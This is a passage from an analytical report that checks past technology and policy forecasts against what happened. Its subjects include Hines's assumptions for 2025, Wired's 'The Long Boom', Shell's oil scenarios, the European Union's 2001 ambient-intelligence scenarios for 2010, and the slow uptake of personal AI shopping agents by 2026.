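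Van der Duin and colleagues conclude that 25 years was too long a horizon for fast-moving fields such as information technology, and that it encouraged contributors to write down their own preferences. They suggest 10 to 20 years for many subjects. They say little about whether ministers used the study, and critics at the time complained that it offered too little to act on. Van der Duin and colleagues think its main benefit was that politicians and officials paid more attention to the future and accepted that they could never know it fully. They may be right, but two of the four reviewers worked for the council.

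### The consultants' assumptions about 2025

Joseph Coates, John Mahaffie and Andy Hines spent three years in the 1990s studying the future of science and technology for 18 large organisations. The sponsors understood the case for offering several futures but insisted on the team's best guess. The resulting book contains 107 assumptions about 2025. The team called 83 of them "highly probable" and considered the other 24 slightly less probable.

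In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Hines graded all the assumptions. He described a five-point scale but used only four labels, rating 71 assumptions as "on track", 24 as "needs a boost", 8 as coming soon and 4 as already happening. None of the labels meant that an assumption had failed. "Needs a boost" meant that it was off course but still plausible, and Hines applied this label even to the assumption that mastodons and at least 20 other species would be brought back from extinction.

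Hines also applied the label "on track" generously. The team had assumed that energy use per person in advanced countries would fall to 66 per cent of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that this would not happen if trends continued, but he marked it on track because he expected a conservation movement to change the trend. Elsewhere he has given a score of 88 per cent, which seems to count the "on track" forecasts as correct, although they still had 16 years to run, and the off-course ones as "essentially correct".

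Hines also asked colleagues in the Association of Professional Futurists to mark the list, and more than a dozen replied. Their average was 3.42 out of 5, against his 4.05. The gap was widest for the two assumptions about managing the world's environment and infrastructure, where they gave 3.04 and he gave 4.50, and it was almost as wide for world tensions. Hines suspected that his colleagues were too caught up in current events, but they were right to be stricter about world tensions. The team had expected unrest to decline substantially after a peak between 1995 and 2010, yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted more armed conflicts involving states in 2024 than in any year since 1946.

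Hines said a proper assessment would have to wait until 2025, but nobody seems to have published one yet. The table is this report's own check of seven assumptions, using figures from the United Nations and US government agencies where possible.

| Assumption for 2025 | Hines's label in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World population of about 8.4 billion | Needs a boost | About 8.2 billion |
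| National, universal health care in the United States | Needs a boost | No such system; about 8% of people uninsured in 2024 |
| A global currency in use | On track | None |
| Energy use per person in advanced countries at 66% of the 1990 level | On track | Still above 80% in the United States |
| 40% of the workforce working outside the traditional office | On track | Between a fifth and a quarter of American workers teleworked |
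| Cars capable of 120 miles per gallon in widespread use | On track | True only if the official equivalent rating for electric cars counts |
| Artificial intelligence as an aid to professionals and ordinary workers | On track | In wide use |

Seven hand-picked items can't give a hit rate, but they suggest that Hines's labels were a poor guide to what happened. Three of the five assumptions he labelled on track failed, while the population forecast he rated lower was only about 2 per cent too high. The team's own ranking was no better on these items, with the global currency among the highly probable assumptions and artificial intelligence at work among the less probable ones.

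The project was meant to influence the sponsors' research spending. Hines argues that a useful forecast is better than a correct one that somebody files away, but he gives no example of a sponsor that changed its research because of the book.

### *The Long Boom* and its ten spoilers

In July 1997 *Wired* published "The Long Boom" by Peter Leyden and Peter Schwartz, the former head of Shell's scenario team. It described 25 years of prosperity, freedom and environmental improvement, driven by new technology and open markets. A sidebar listed ten things that could cut the boom short.

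Schwartz and Leyden's technology forecasts held up best. In *The end of the Long Boom*, Dunn (2022) notes that they expected a chip with a billion transistors around 2010 and that Intel got there in 2005. They also expected videophones to catch on around 2005. Dunn cites the 2007 iPhone as evidence for this, but it could not make video calls. Skype, however, introduced them at about the predicted time. The technology forecasts that failed were mostly about energy and space. Electric cars did not end the age of oil in 2008, and nobody had landed on Mars by 2020.

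Forecasts about politics and society did much worse. China did not become democratic as it grew richer, Britain did not adopt the euro, and Russia did not become a stable market economy. Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom* lists among the painful failures a prediction that American tax revenue would rise sharply by about 2000 and solve the deficit problem. Schwartz and Leyden deserve more credit for this prediction, because the federal government ran surpluses from 1998 to 2001. They were right about the date but wrong to think the surpluses would last.

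The sidebar became more famous than the article. In 2021 people shared it so widely that Snopes investigated and confirmed it was real in *Did Wired Mag Publish ‘Scary Accurate’ Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021). The sidebar's warnings included a new cold war between China and the United States, a kleptocracy in Russia, climate change, terrorism, soaring energy prices and an influenza-like epidemic.

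Leyden has said that all ten warnings came true "in some form", but several would fail if held to the same standard as hopeful predictions. One was that "Europe's integration process grinds to a halt", but the European Union admitted 13 new members between 2004 and 2013, although Britain later left. Another was that new technologies would "turn out to be a bust", but the smartphone was a success.

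Leyden adds that the spoilers did not stop the boom, citing the internet's growth from 25 million users to 4 billion, the rise of China's economy and the climb in American share prices. But he and Schwartz had presented the spoilers as things that could end the boom. If all ten happened, they were wrong either about how dangerous the spoilers were or about the boom. Karpf objects that people learn nothing from their old predictions if they reinterpret them until they seem right.

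He also points out that the article barely discusses the spoilers. Schwartz and Leyden did not estimate how likely each was or suggest how to prevent it, so a health minister reading the epidemic warning in 1997 would have learned only that epidemics are possible. A warning can also prompt action that prevents what it predicts. EUISS's *What we got wrong*, an analysis from the European Union's security research institute, gives the example of the ozone layer, where predictions of further damage led governments to ban the chemicals responsible. Anyone scoring those predictions would have to treat them as conditional on governments doing nothing.

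### Did Shell's scenarios change its decisions?

Shell's oil scenarios are the usual example of a warning that worked. In *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, the historian Turnbull (2022) tested this story against British government records and the papers of Shell's Pierre Wack. In June 1971 Wack presented three futures for oil to Shell's executives, who did little in response. In September 1972 he warned them of a break in the oil market, probably around an OPEC meeting planned for 1975.

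The embargo came in October 1973. Wack was right about the event but two years out on its date, in a forecast that looked only about three years ahead. The 30 per cent rule for dates allows an error of about eleven months over that period, so one of the most celebrated successes in foresight would count as a miss. That result reflects the harshness of the rule over short horizons more than the quality of Wack's forecast.

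Shell's figures for demand were much less accurate. Its planners expected the world's oil consumption to double by 1985, but it was only slightly higher that year than in 1973. An earlier study by Wack's colleague Ted Newland had estimated that demand would grow by 110 million barrels a day by 2000, but the world's total consumption that year was less than 80 million. But Newland doubted that the industry could supply so much oil without international conflict, so he was describing a problem more than predicting an outcome.

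Shell (2013) says that its 1973 scenarios brought it billions of dollars by leading it to sell refineries and other installations or not to replace them. The company has an obvious interest in this account. The historian Bretton Fosbrook has questioned whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Turnbull agrees that Wack and his admirers inflated the story, but concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company.

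The clearest example is the executives' decision to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Wack and his colleagues visited some of these governments in October 1973, the month the embargo began, which left very little time to prepare. Turnbull argues that the team's ideas still reached Edward Heath's government in Britain, partly through former Shell employees and staff on loan from oil companies. Shell promoted energy saving partly to discourage governments from taking over the oil industry. Its scenarios probably influenced policy, but they were also a form of lobbying.

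According to Harvard Business Review (2013), even Shell nearly shut down its scenario work at least three times, and for long periods its leaders struggled to see the value of it.

### Can a set of scenarios be too wide to fail?

Schwartz and Leyden's article combined a single hopeful scenario with a sidebar of possible disasters, which together covered nearly every outcome. Karpf calls scenarios of this kind predictions with built-in "plausible deniability".

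For numbers, there is a fairly good answer. Forecasters can state a range and how sure they are that the outcome will fall inside it, and statisticians can then use a measure called the interval score. For a range that should contain the outcome with 80 per cent probability, it is

score = width of the range + 10 × distance from the outcome to the range,

where the distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. Lower is better. Suppose the outcome is 120. A forecaster who gave a range of 110 to 130 scores 20. One who gave 40 to 200 also covered the outcome but scores 160. One who gave 100 to 115 missed it and scores 15 + 10 × 5 = 65, which is still much better than the forecaster who ruled out almost nothing. The Dutch council never stated how confident it was in its two variants, so nobody can calculate this score for them.

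A range of scenarios can also cover the actual value of each variable and still miss how those values combine. The council's two variants differed mainly in economic growth, as if the rest of Dutch life would follow from it. Growth turned out close to variant A, but oil was much cheaper than the experts had expected, and total travel was midway between the variants. A minister who relied on variant A alone would have planned for roughly the right growth but the wrong energy prices.

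Most scenarios describe events in words, and no formula measures how wide a range of outcomes they cover. Scenario writers could at least list in advance the outcomes they consider too unlikely to include. Readers could then see whether the set ruled anything out, and whether any of the excluded outcomes happened.

Sets of scenarios seem more likely to leave out the event that matters than to be so broad that they include everything. The European Environment Agency's review describes an examination of 20 scenario studies of American national security, all of which tended to extend the worries of their day into the future. A separate comparison of 22 scenario studies found that half contained no sudden break with existing trends, including all of those built on computer models.

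### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

The European Environment Agency's review was sceptical overall, and its one encouraging study of company performance looks weaker in the detailed notes. Results were mixed among British water companies. IT consultancies that used scenarios had better profits and returns on investment, but the link between using scenarios and measures of customer service was weaker.

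Some psychological evidence is more encouraging. In one laboratory experiment, people who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is an improvement if they had been overconfident. The same researcher cautioned that adding detail makes a scenario more believable but less likely to come true. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

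Researchers tried three ways of presenting the risks of climate change to managers, technical staff and elected officials of a water agency in southern California. They presented ordinary scenarios, forecasts with probabilities, and the results of a method called scenario discovery, in which analysts use many runs of a computer model to find the conditions under which a plan fails. The participants found the ordinary scenarios easiest to follow and explain, but scenario discovery gave them the most useful information for choosing a plan.

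The European Environment Agency's review found no study that had thoroughly tested, against organisations' past performance, whether scenarios lead to strategies that work under a wide range of conditions. Ten years later, *Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) followed one company, again Shell, for long enough to begin such a test. It covered Shell's development of oil and gas fields off the Russian island of Sakhalin between 1994 and 2016.

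Shell's scenarios missed some major events in the Russian energy market, but they anticipated that gas would become more important than oil, that control of gas transport would matter, and that Vladimir Putin's government would seek more control over Russia's reserves. Vecchiato concludes from company documents and interviews that managers who had already considered these possibilities noticed changes sooner than their rivals and responded better, even to events that no scenario had included. In 2009 Shell became the first foreign company to produce and export gas from Russia.

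This is the best support among these cases for the claim that a scenario can be wrong about events and still be useful. But the evidence depends partly on the memories of people who built or used the scenarios, and Shell was also the first large oil company to sign a production agreement with the Russian government, which could explain some of its lead. The assessment also depends on the period considered. State-controlled Gazprom took majority control of the Sakhalin project in 2007, halving Shell's share, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Shell announced that it would leave.

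## How close did Europe's scenarios of everyday life in 2010 come?

The European stories of life in 2010 helped direct public research, whereas Shell's scenarios guided one company's investments. By the end of 2010, the communication networks in the stories mostly existed, but the personal agents, programs that store information about their users and act for them with some freedom, did not. More of the technology arrived over the next fifteen years, so the stories score about twice as well in 2026 as in 2010.

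### Who wrote the scenarios, and what happens in them

The Information Society Technologies Advisory Group (ISTAG), a panel from industry and research that advised the European Commission, ordered the scenarios in May 2000. Martin Schuurmans, an executive at the Dutch electronics company Philips, chaired the working group. The Commission's foresight institute in Seville ran the project with the Commission's information technology department. Philips had also supplied the central idea, "ambient intelligence". In *The AMI innovation narrative*, Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon trace the term to a presentation at the company in June 1998.

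Ten of the 35 experts whom Ducatel and colleagues list worked for Philips, Nokia, Ericsson, IBM, France Telecom or British Telecom, and three were Commission officials. Many of the people imagining the technology therefore worked for companies that hoped to sell it. The main group met twice during 2000 and arranged its four stories along two axes:

| | Efficiency | Sociability |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Maria | Dimitrios |
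| **Community** | Carmen | Annette and Solomon |

In one scenario, Maria, a business traveller, lands in a Far Eastern country with a single device on her wrist. Her hire car opens as she approaches, and her hotel room adjusts to her tastes. Her personal software agent has already agreed with the hotel's and car-hire company's agents on a price for driving into the city centre.

Dimitrios works for a food company and wears a "Digital Me" that answers his calls in an imitation of his voice. It stalls his wife, who hates the device in the longer version of the story, until it classifies her call as urgent. Meanwhile, it helps a stranger who has left home without his heart medicine.

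In one scenario, Carmen asks aloud for a lift to work and gets one from a stranger. She orders groceries on her fridge's screen and collects them from a locker after the shop has closed. When pollution rises, the city automatically lowers the top speed of every vehicle.

Annette and Solomon belong to an environmental studies group whose members are aged 10 to 75. The room greets them, discusses their homework, plans their day and confers with a human mentor.

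The experts then worked backwards from the stories to the technology that each one needed. They arrived at five requirements:

1. hardware that people barely notice
2. mobile and fixed networks that work as one
3. very large networks of devices that can organise themselves for a task
4. interfaces that feel natural, using speech and gesture
5. dependability and security

The annexes show that the experts expected less than the short stories suggest. Dimitrios's device relies on recognising speech and speakers in noisy everyday places, and his annex says that such developments "are not expected by 2010", although the main text calls his story "nearer term". Maria's annex explains that most places she visits have only patchy coverage, so she usually still carries several devices.

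### Seventeen claims, marked for 2010 and 2026

In the table below, "yes" means people in several places could buy or use what the story describes. "Partly" means only some of it existed, or it existed in only a few places. Claims about public behaviour are judged more strictly, by whether large numbers of people were doing what the story describes. The marks for 2026 mostly follow *How close are we to a vision for 2010?* (Eden, 2026), in which the technology blogger Terence Eden goes through the stories almost line by line.

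| Group | Claim | Story | 2010 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | One small device replaces laptop, phone and organiser on a business trip | Maria | Partly | Partly |
| Devices | A hire car opens for its driver and starts without a key | Maria | Partly | Yes |
| Devices | A fridge lists missing ingredients and takes the order | Carmen | No | Partly |
| Networks | A call reaches a driver through the car's speakers | Maria | Yes | Yes |
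| Networks | Live guidance steers drivers around traffic jams | Carmen | Yes | Yes |
| Networks | A distant expert joins a study group by video | Annette | Yes | Yes |
| Interfaces | Travellers walk through immigration without stopping | Maria | No | Partly |
| Interfaces | Guests control a hotel room by voice | Maria | No | Partly |
| Interfaces | Two children talk by video with live translation | Dimitrios | No | Yes |
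| Agents | An agent negotiates prices with other companies' agents | Maria | No | No |
| Agents | A digital double answers calls and judges their urgency | Dimitrios | No | Partly |
| Agents | Software discusses students' work and plans their day | Annette | No | Partly |
| Public behaviour | People give up mobile phones for public terminals | Dimitrios | No | No |
| Public behaviour | Commuters take same-morning lifts from strangers | Carmen | No | Partly |
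| Public behaviour | Drivers pay automatically to enter busy parts of a city | Carmen | Yes | Yes |
| Public behaviour | Drivers accept city-wide control of their top speed | Carmen | No | No |
| Public behaviour | Shoppers collect orders from lockers | Carmen | Partly | Yes |

If "partly" counts as half, the stories score 5.5 out of 17 (32 per cent) for 2010 and 10.5 (62 per cent) for 2026. A different selection of claims would change these percentages. Including Annette's holographic projections, for example, would have added a miss in both years. The difference between groups of claims is more reliable. All three network claims had come true by 2010, but none of the agent claims had, even partly.

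Allowing for lateness hardly improves the scenarios' record. Some studies of forecasts allow a margin of 30 per cent, which would extend a nine-year horizon to late 2012. Amazon opened its first lockers in 2011, within that margin, but Skype did not begin testing live translation of calls with the public until the end of 2014.

The results also cast doubt on the experts' expectation that Carmen's infrastructure-heavy world would come true after Maria's and Dimitrios's. Carmen's claims scored 2.5 out of 6 for 2010, Maria's 2 out of 6 and Dimitrios's 0 out of 3, though these numbers are too small to rank Carmen above Maria. One reason Carmen's claims did no worse than the others is that drivers didn't have to wait for cities to install sensors everywhere. As Eden notes, private companies provided the traffic guidance, using satellite positioning.

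Some of the successes needed little foresight. In 2001, Mercedes was already selling cars that unlocked and started without a key, drivers could buy satellite navigation, and Singapore had charged for busy roads electronically since 1998. Anyone who expected existing products to spread would have predicted all of these. The same assumption would have failed for the internet-connected fridge, which LG had launched in 2000 and few people wanted. Live translation between a European child and an Egyptian child was a much bolder idea, though the technology arrived late.

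### Where Eden's verdicts need correcting

Eden judges the scenarios alone and doesn't set out fixed rules. For example, he accepts a phone as a good substitute for Maria's wrist device, which is reasonable but generous. Several of his other verdicts look different when compared with outside evidence.

He says that travellers at immigration must still hold their passports on a reader. That is true at most airports, but Dubai opened a "smart tunnel" in 2018 that identifies passengers by their faces and eyes as they walk, and Singapore began letting its residents through without passports in 2024. Both systems provide part of Maria's experience, though neither relies on a device worn by the traveller.

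Eden also says the original idea of ride-sharing is over because professional drivers have taken over. This describes Uber, but the French company BlaBlaCar still matches private drivers with passengers and has run a separate service for commuters since 2017. Most commuters don't travel this way, so "partly" is a fairer mark than "yes" or "no".

He is right that parcel lockers have arrived, but his example, Amazon, could suggest that they came only after 2010. Germany's postal service began testing lockers in 2001 and had about 2,500 by 2010.

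Eden's harshest verdict is on Maria's personal agent, which he calls "not even close". That is too harsh about what the technology can do, because by 2026 AI assistants could search for travel, book it and pay. But the story also depends on hotels and car-hire companies having agents that bargain with the customer's agent, and they generally did not. He is also right that drivers have not handed control of their speed to cities. Since 2024 the European Union has required speed assistance in new cars, but drivers can override it or switch it off.

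### The dated milestones

The experts also dated some of the technical steps on the way to 2010, though Ducatel and colleagues call the timeline "impressionistic". It placed the arrival of services "integrating Bluetooth and ADSL" at the beginning of 2002. Bluetooth is a short-range radio link, and ADSL carries broadband over telephone lines. Both were on sale by then, so the forecast could be counted as correct. But if it meant a single service that combined them, it was three years early, because British Telecom launched a phone that connected over Bluetooth to a home broadband line in 2005.

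They expected third-generation mobile networks at about the same time. Japan's first network opened in October 2001, slightly ahead of the forecast, but Britain's opened only in March 2003.

The experts thought that common platforms, which would let many kinds of devices work together, had to emerge around 2003 or 2004. This mostly did not happen. Electronics companies including Philips, Nokia and Sony formed an alliance in 2003 to help home devices share music, pictures and video, but it covered only a small part of what the stories needed. A widely backed standard for connecting household devices did not appear until 2022, and Eden still found very little standardisation in 2026.

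The experts forecast that in 2008 or 2009 manufacturers would be moving from microelectronics to hybrids of micro- and nano-scale devices. If size alone counts, the change came early, because chip makers were mass-producing chips with features smaller than 100 nanometres by 2004. If the forecast meant joining a new kind of nano-scale component to ordinary chips, that had not happened on a large scale by 2009. The wording supports either reading, so the fairest mark is "cannot decide". The experts also expected self-assembling nanotechnologies to reach the market from around 2015, but these have not become a standard way of making electronics.

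The group set no firm date for software that could hold a dialogue and negotiate. It expected this ability to spread gradually, without a single major breakthrough. Progress was indeed slow for two decades, until large language models brought a sudden improvement in the 2020s.

### Advertising, users' content and the off-switch

Some of the best forecasts concerned business. Ducatel and colleagues listed "free" services paid for by advertising, and services built on information that very large groups of users would give away. Dimitrios's annex describes companies giving young people free devices, then earning money from personal profiles, targeted advertising and matching people with similar interests. Apart from the free devices, this is a good description of the social networks that appeared a few years later.

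The scenarios deserve only modest credit. Advertising already funded free websites in 2001, Google had begun selling advertisements beside its search results, and Wikipedia opened a month before the scenarios came out. The experts also acknowledged that they had not found a convincing way to pay for the fast networks that all their services required.

Burgelman, one of the compilers, later criticized how they had treated social life online. In *Slow Food, Slow Growth….Slow Ict.The Environmental Intelligence Perspective* (2009), he says that nobody had heard of Web 2.0, by which he means sites such as YouTube and Facebook where users supply the content. He says the experts had imagined large databases serving individuals and had underestimated the power of social interaction. That seems slightly unfair to Dimitrios's annex, but the stories themselves support Burgelman, because their characters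 get a great deal of help from software and publish almost nothing.

The experts were more consistent about trust. They wanted ordinary people to have an "off-switch" within reach, and Maria sometimes uses hers in the annex about her scenario. They worried about identity theft and people losing access to everything when a digital identity failed. They also thought anyone who refused to join would have fewer choices over time, because companies would stop paying to run older services alongside the new ones. People without smartphones now have this problem when they try to park or use a bank.

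A statement that people will need an off-switch is advice, so we can't mark it true or false, but we can check whether anyone followed it. Researchers appear not to have followed it for years. In a 2008 foreword quoted by Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon, Emile Aarts, the Philips scientist who led much of the work on ambient intelligence, admitted that researchers had "hardly paid attention" to trust, security and the law. He was introducing the results of a project, launched by the Commission in 2005, that had written "dark scenarios" in which the same technology excluded people or exposed their private data.

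The products that reached the public have a similar weakness. Streitz, Charitos and colleagues (2019) argue in *Grand challenges for ambient intelligence and implications for design contexts* that people in "smart" public spaces are usually unaware of what sensors record about them. Switching off their phones does not stop a camera on a lamp post from recording them.

### How the field judged itself

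Researchers began to test the vision soon after the scenarios appeared. In 2002 Philips opened HomeLab, an artificial home where hidden cameras recorded how people used prototypes. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon later visited a related laboratory that had built an interactive shop window, which tracked a shopper's gaze and displayed the shoes she was looking at. The sensors worked, but the designers had overlooked that people often shop in pairs, and the system had no way to determine whose gaze to follow. Some people were also uncomfortable with the size of the display.

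By 2006 the leaders of the field were more cautious than the scenarios had been. Aarts and Encarnação (2006), in *Into Ambient Intelligence*, wrote that bringing the whole vision into daily life "still requires a major effort". Aarts and Grotenhuis (2009), in *Ambient intelligence 2.0*, said that the original ideas "no longer hold". They argued that people wanted a balance between their own needs, society's and the planet's, not technology that drove them to be as productive as possible. They called this balance "synergetic prosperity".

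Their examples were much more modest than Maria's journey. One was a hospital scanning suite where children could play a game that prepared them to lie still. Philips had first installed it in Chicago in 2005.

Aarts and Grotenhuis explained the change mainly by a shift in what people wanted, which they linked to the financial crisis and concern about the environment. This may be partly true, but it is also convenient for the inventors, who then don't have to explain why they failed to deliver the technology. People did want some of what it offered. They were buying smartphones in large numbers, and Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon point out that an iPhone could already do more or less what Maria needed.

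Looking back in the same year, Burgelman called the technology in the scenarios "on the mark" but accepted that they would miss the 2010 date. He thought only two of the original obstacles still mattered, batteries and software that could anticipate what people needed. His evidence on software was weak. He claimed it had already moved well beyond the expectations of 2000, and gave the example of a phone that recommended a restaurant to suit its owner's profile. Yet he conceded in the same article that people still did not live in environments that helped them without being asked. He was more accurate about batteries, which Eden still lists as a limit on wearable devices in 2026.

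The most damaging assessment came from José and colleagues in 2010, whom Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon quote at length. José and colleagues expected a decade of work to have produced lasting principles and a growing list of solved problems. They found research teams still building systems to match the scenarios, "very often from scratch". Central features such as anticipating people's needs were far from achieved, and researchers increasingly doubted whether those features were worth having.

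A later assessment was much more positive. Markopoulos (2016), in a retrospective for the field's journal, argued that people largely lived in an era of ambient intelligence already, although "true intelligence" remained elusive. The rapid spread of smartphones and connected devices in the six years between the two assessments explains some of the difference, but José and colleagues were also applying a higher standard. Ambient intelligence had arrived by 2016 if the term means computing that surrounds people, but not if it means surroundings that understand them.

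In *Introduction to the thematic issue on Reflections and advances in Ambient Intelligence*, De Ruyter, Kameas and Mavrommati (2016) were pleased that users were now driving research in the field. Three years later, Streitz and colleagues complained that technology was driving most of the "smart" products on the market, and that the term "ambient intelligence" had lost ground to "artificial intelligence" and "smart". Both could be right, because the first view was about research and the second about products, which other people were selling.

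### Did the vision help European research or misdirect it?

The vision clearly influenced spending. According to ISTAG's 2003 review, *Ambient Intelligence*, the concept supplied the guiding principles for information technology in the European Union's Sixth Framework Programme. Gunnarsdóttir and Arribas-Ayllon put the budget for the related research in electronics, materials and engineering at €3.7 billion over four years. The Union would have funded a large information technology programme even without the four scenarios, so they don't account for all of that money. They did affect what researchers said the money was for, and probably which projects researchers proposed.

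The vision was useful because it brought psychologists, designers and sociologists into work that engineers might otherwise have done alone, and gave companies and universities in many countries a common goal. Research on sensors and embedded computing also had uses in cars and factories, although Ducatel and colleagues wrote no story about industry.

The strongest evidence of harm is José and colleagues' account of researchers repeatedly building from scratch. ISTAG had seen the danger and said in its 2003 review that future scenarios should treat ambient intelligence as an "imagined concept" rather than a set of specified requirements. But the 2001 scenarios came with requirements, timelines and research topics attached, so it isn't surprising that researchers used them as a specification. A team could satisfy its funders by demonstrating a smart room without producing anything the next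 team could use.

The stories also placed much of the intelligence in hotels, roads and public buildings. In the annex to Maria's story, the experts recognised that progress would depend on how often owners replaced them. People replace a phone every few years, while a hotel or traffic system may last for decades. This was a good reason to expect the personal device to take over many of the jobs the stories gave to the surroundings, but the experts did not draw that conclusion. In Dimitrios's story, his friends have even stopped carrying phones because public terminals are everywhere.

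Eden blames the shortfall on a lack of open standards and public investment, and thinks that most of the scenarios would be possible today with both. Standards would help Maria's agent exchange data with her hotel's systems, but they could not have given Dimitrios reliable speech recognition in 2010, which the annex to his scenario said would not be ready. Nor would they make drivers willing to let a city slow down their cars.

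On the available evidence, the vision did more to help attract and coordinate money than to help choose problems researchers could build on. A stronger test would compare its projects with similar European projects outside the theme, and count how many results other researchers or companies later used.

The vision also failed to protect Europe's position in mobile phones, which the experts had listed among Europe's main strengths. In 2003 ISTAG warned that non-European companies might extend their dominance of operating systems into the new field. Nokia, which had sent two people to the scenario group, was then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. Within a decade, most new smartphones ran on software from Google or Apple.

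## Why did the predicted personal agents lag behind the predicted devices?

By 2010 people could buy much of the hardware in the European stories, but not the software that negotiated for Maria or answered calls for Dimitrios. One reason is that a device has to do only one job, such as carrying video, to be worth buying. A personal agent has to understand a request, know what its user would want and deal with many different companies, and a failure at any of these can make the whole task fail.

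### Apple's 1987 vision and what followed

Companies were promoting personal agents long before 2001. Mac History's *Knowledge Navigator (1987/88)* describes Apple's 1987 video for an imaginary product, the Knowledge Navigator, in which a professor uses a tablet-style computer and talks to an animated "butler" on its screen. In *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*, Willison (2024) calls the butler Phil and thinks recent AI demonstrations have come fascinatingly close to him.

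The Knowledge Navigator video is weak evidence of what Apple's engineers thought they could build, or by when, because Apple made it for marketing. Colligan (2011), in *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*, recalls that people in higher education were complaining that Apple had no vision, while NeXT, Steve Jobs's new company, was showing them its unreleased products. Colligan ran Apple's marketing to universities and paid for the video out of that budget, so that Apple's chief executive could end a conference speech with it. His team finished it in six weeks, and he says it had "nothing to do with our product strategy". The general public saw it in January 1988 because Apple's head of products was not ready to present the real strategy at a trade show, and journalists took it for Apple's new vision.

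The predicted tablet arrived before the predicted agent. Apple began selling the iPad in April 2010 and bought the start-up Siri later that month, but Siri's software was only the beginning of an agent like the one the professor uses in Knowledge Navigator. *Siri Acquisition Brings Apple Much Closer to the 'Knowledge Navigator' Concept* (2010) traces that software to CALO, a research project that aimed to build a system able to learn from experience and advice.

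### The five parts of a personal agent

The predicted agent combined at least five abilities, which became usable at very different times. The dates below are approximate because most of these abilities improved gradually.

| Ability | Good enough for ordinary users | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech | Short commands from 2011, open conversation from about 2023 | Everyday |
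| Knowing its user | Shopping tastes from the late 1990s, memory of past conversations from about 2024 | Common in simple forms |
| Acting across services | From about 2025, with frequent mistakes | Millions of people have tried it, but agents place under 1% of US online orders |
| Negotiating with other agents | Long established in financial markets, not in everyday purchases | Very rare among consumers |
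| Deciding alone | For small, limited purchases from about 2025 | Rare |

The professor's conversation with Phil needed more than speech recognition. Siri reached the iPhone in 2011 and could set an alarm or send a dictated message, but it handled follow-up questions and unusual requests badly. Large language models mostly solved this problem in the 2020s.

Whether agents know their users is harder to judge, because having someone's data is different from understanding what they want. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States in September 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* that it can connect to a user's email, calendar and health information. Meta's *Introducing Muse* adds that it learns from conversations.

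A test by the payment company Visa that autumn suggests that personal agents still often fail at shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57 per cent of the trips, or about 190 out of 330, ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. The agents could operate the shops' websites, but they often chose the wrong product. Many misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games.

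Five fairly good abilities can make a poor agent. If an errand required all five, and each worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the errand would succeed about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵).

Meta says Muse can also negotiate for its user, but sending a message that asks for a discount is different from bargaining with the hotel's and car-hire company's software, as Maria's agent did. Computer programs have traded with one another on stock exchanges for decades, but that works because the traders have accepted common rules and are buying and selling identical items. A hotel room with parking and a permit to drive into the city is much harder to standardise.

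### What people let agents do

Within weeks of Muse's launch, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to Meta's internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By late October Americans had downloaded it about 10.2 million times, but only 30 per cent of its US users were still using it after seven days, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Meta spent an estimated 39 per cent of its own advertising money on Muse that month, so the downloads partly reflect the size of the campaign.

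Shopping provides the best evidence of what people delegate, because companies count orders. Forter, a company that screens online payments for fraud, counts an order as an agent's only if the software did everything from finding the product to paying for it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) found 197 times as many such orders around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the biggest American sales days, as in the previous year's peak season.

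Growth on that scale mostly reflects a low starting point. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the head of the marketing company Accenture Song put agents' share of American purchases on the two days below 1 per cent. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) gives 0.4 per cent of transactions, or one in 250. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) gives about one order in 6,150.

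The last two figures differ by a factor of 25, and Huxiu's own numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that agents accounted for 0.2 per cent of the money spent, half their share of transactions, but that their average order was worth more than twice an ordinary one. If the averages and the shares covered the same orders, agents would account for about 0.9 per cent of the money. The figures probably describe different groups of shops or different periods. They still show that agents placed very few of the orders, although more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose.

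These shares allow a rough check of Visa's December 2025 prediction that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Visa and Partners Complete AI Transactions, Setting Stage for Mainstream Adoption*. Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday and $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday, the latter according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). At $98 an order, the average for direct purchases on Forter's network, they placed about 290 million orders. Agents would have placed roughly 48,000 of these if Manic's share is right and 1.2 million if Huxiu's is. Both estimates fall short of the millions Visa predicted, though Visa could still be right if enough people used agents on other days or in other countries.

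Evidence on bookings and replies is thinner. Forter's agents buy travel, with an average order of $509, and Forrester's *Managing AI Agent Commerce Fraud* (2026) notes that people also use agents for restaurant reservations. Muse can send emails, but Meta has not said how many go out without the user reading them first. Copying a person's voice, as Dimitrios's device did, is now easy, but Eden thinks most people would rather send a quick text than have a machine speak for them.

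### Was the language technology missing?

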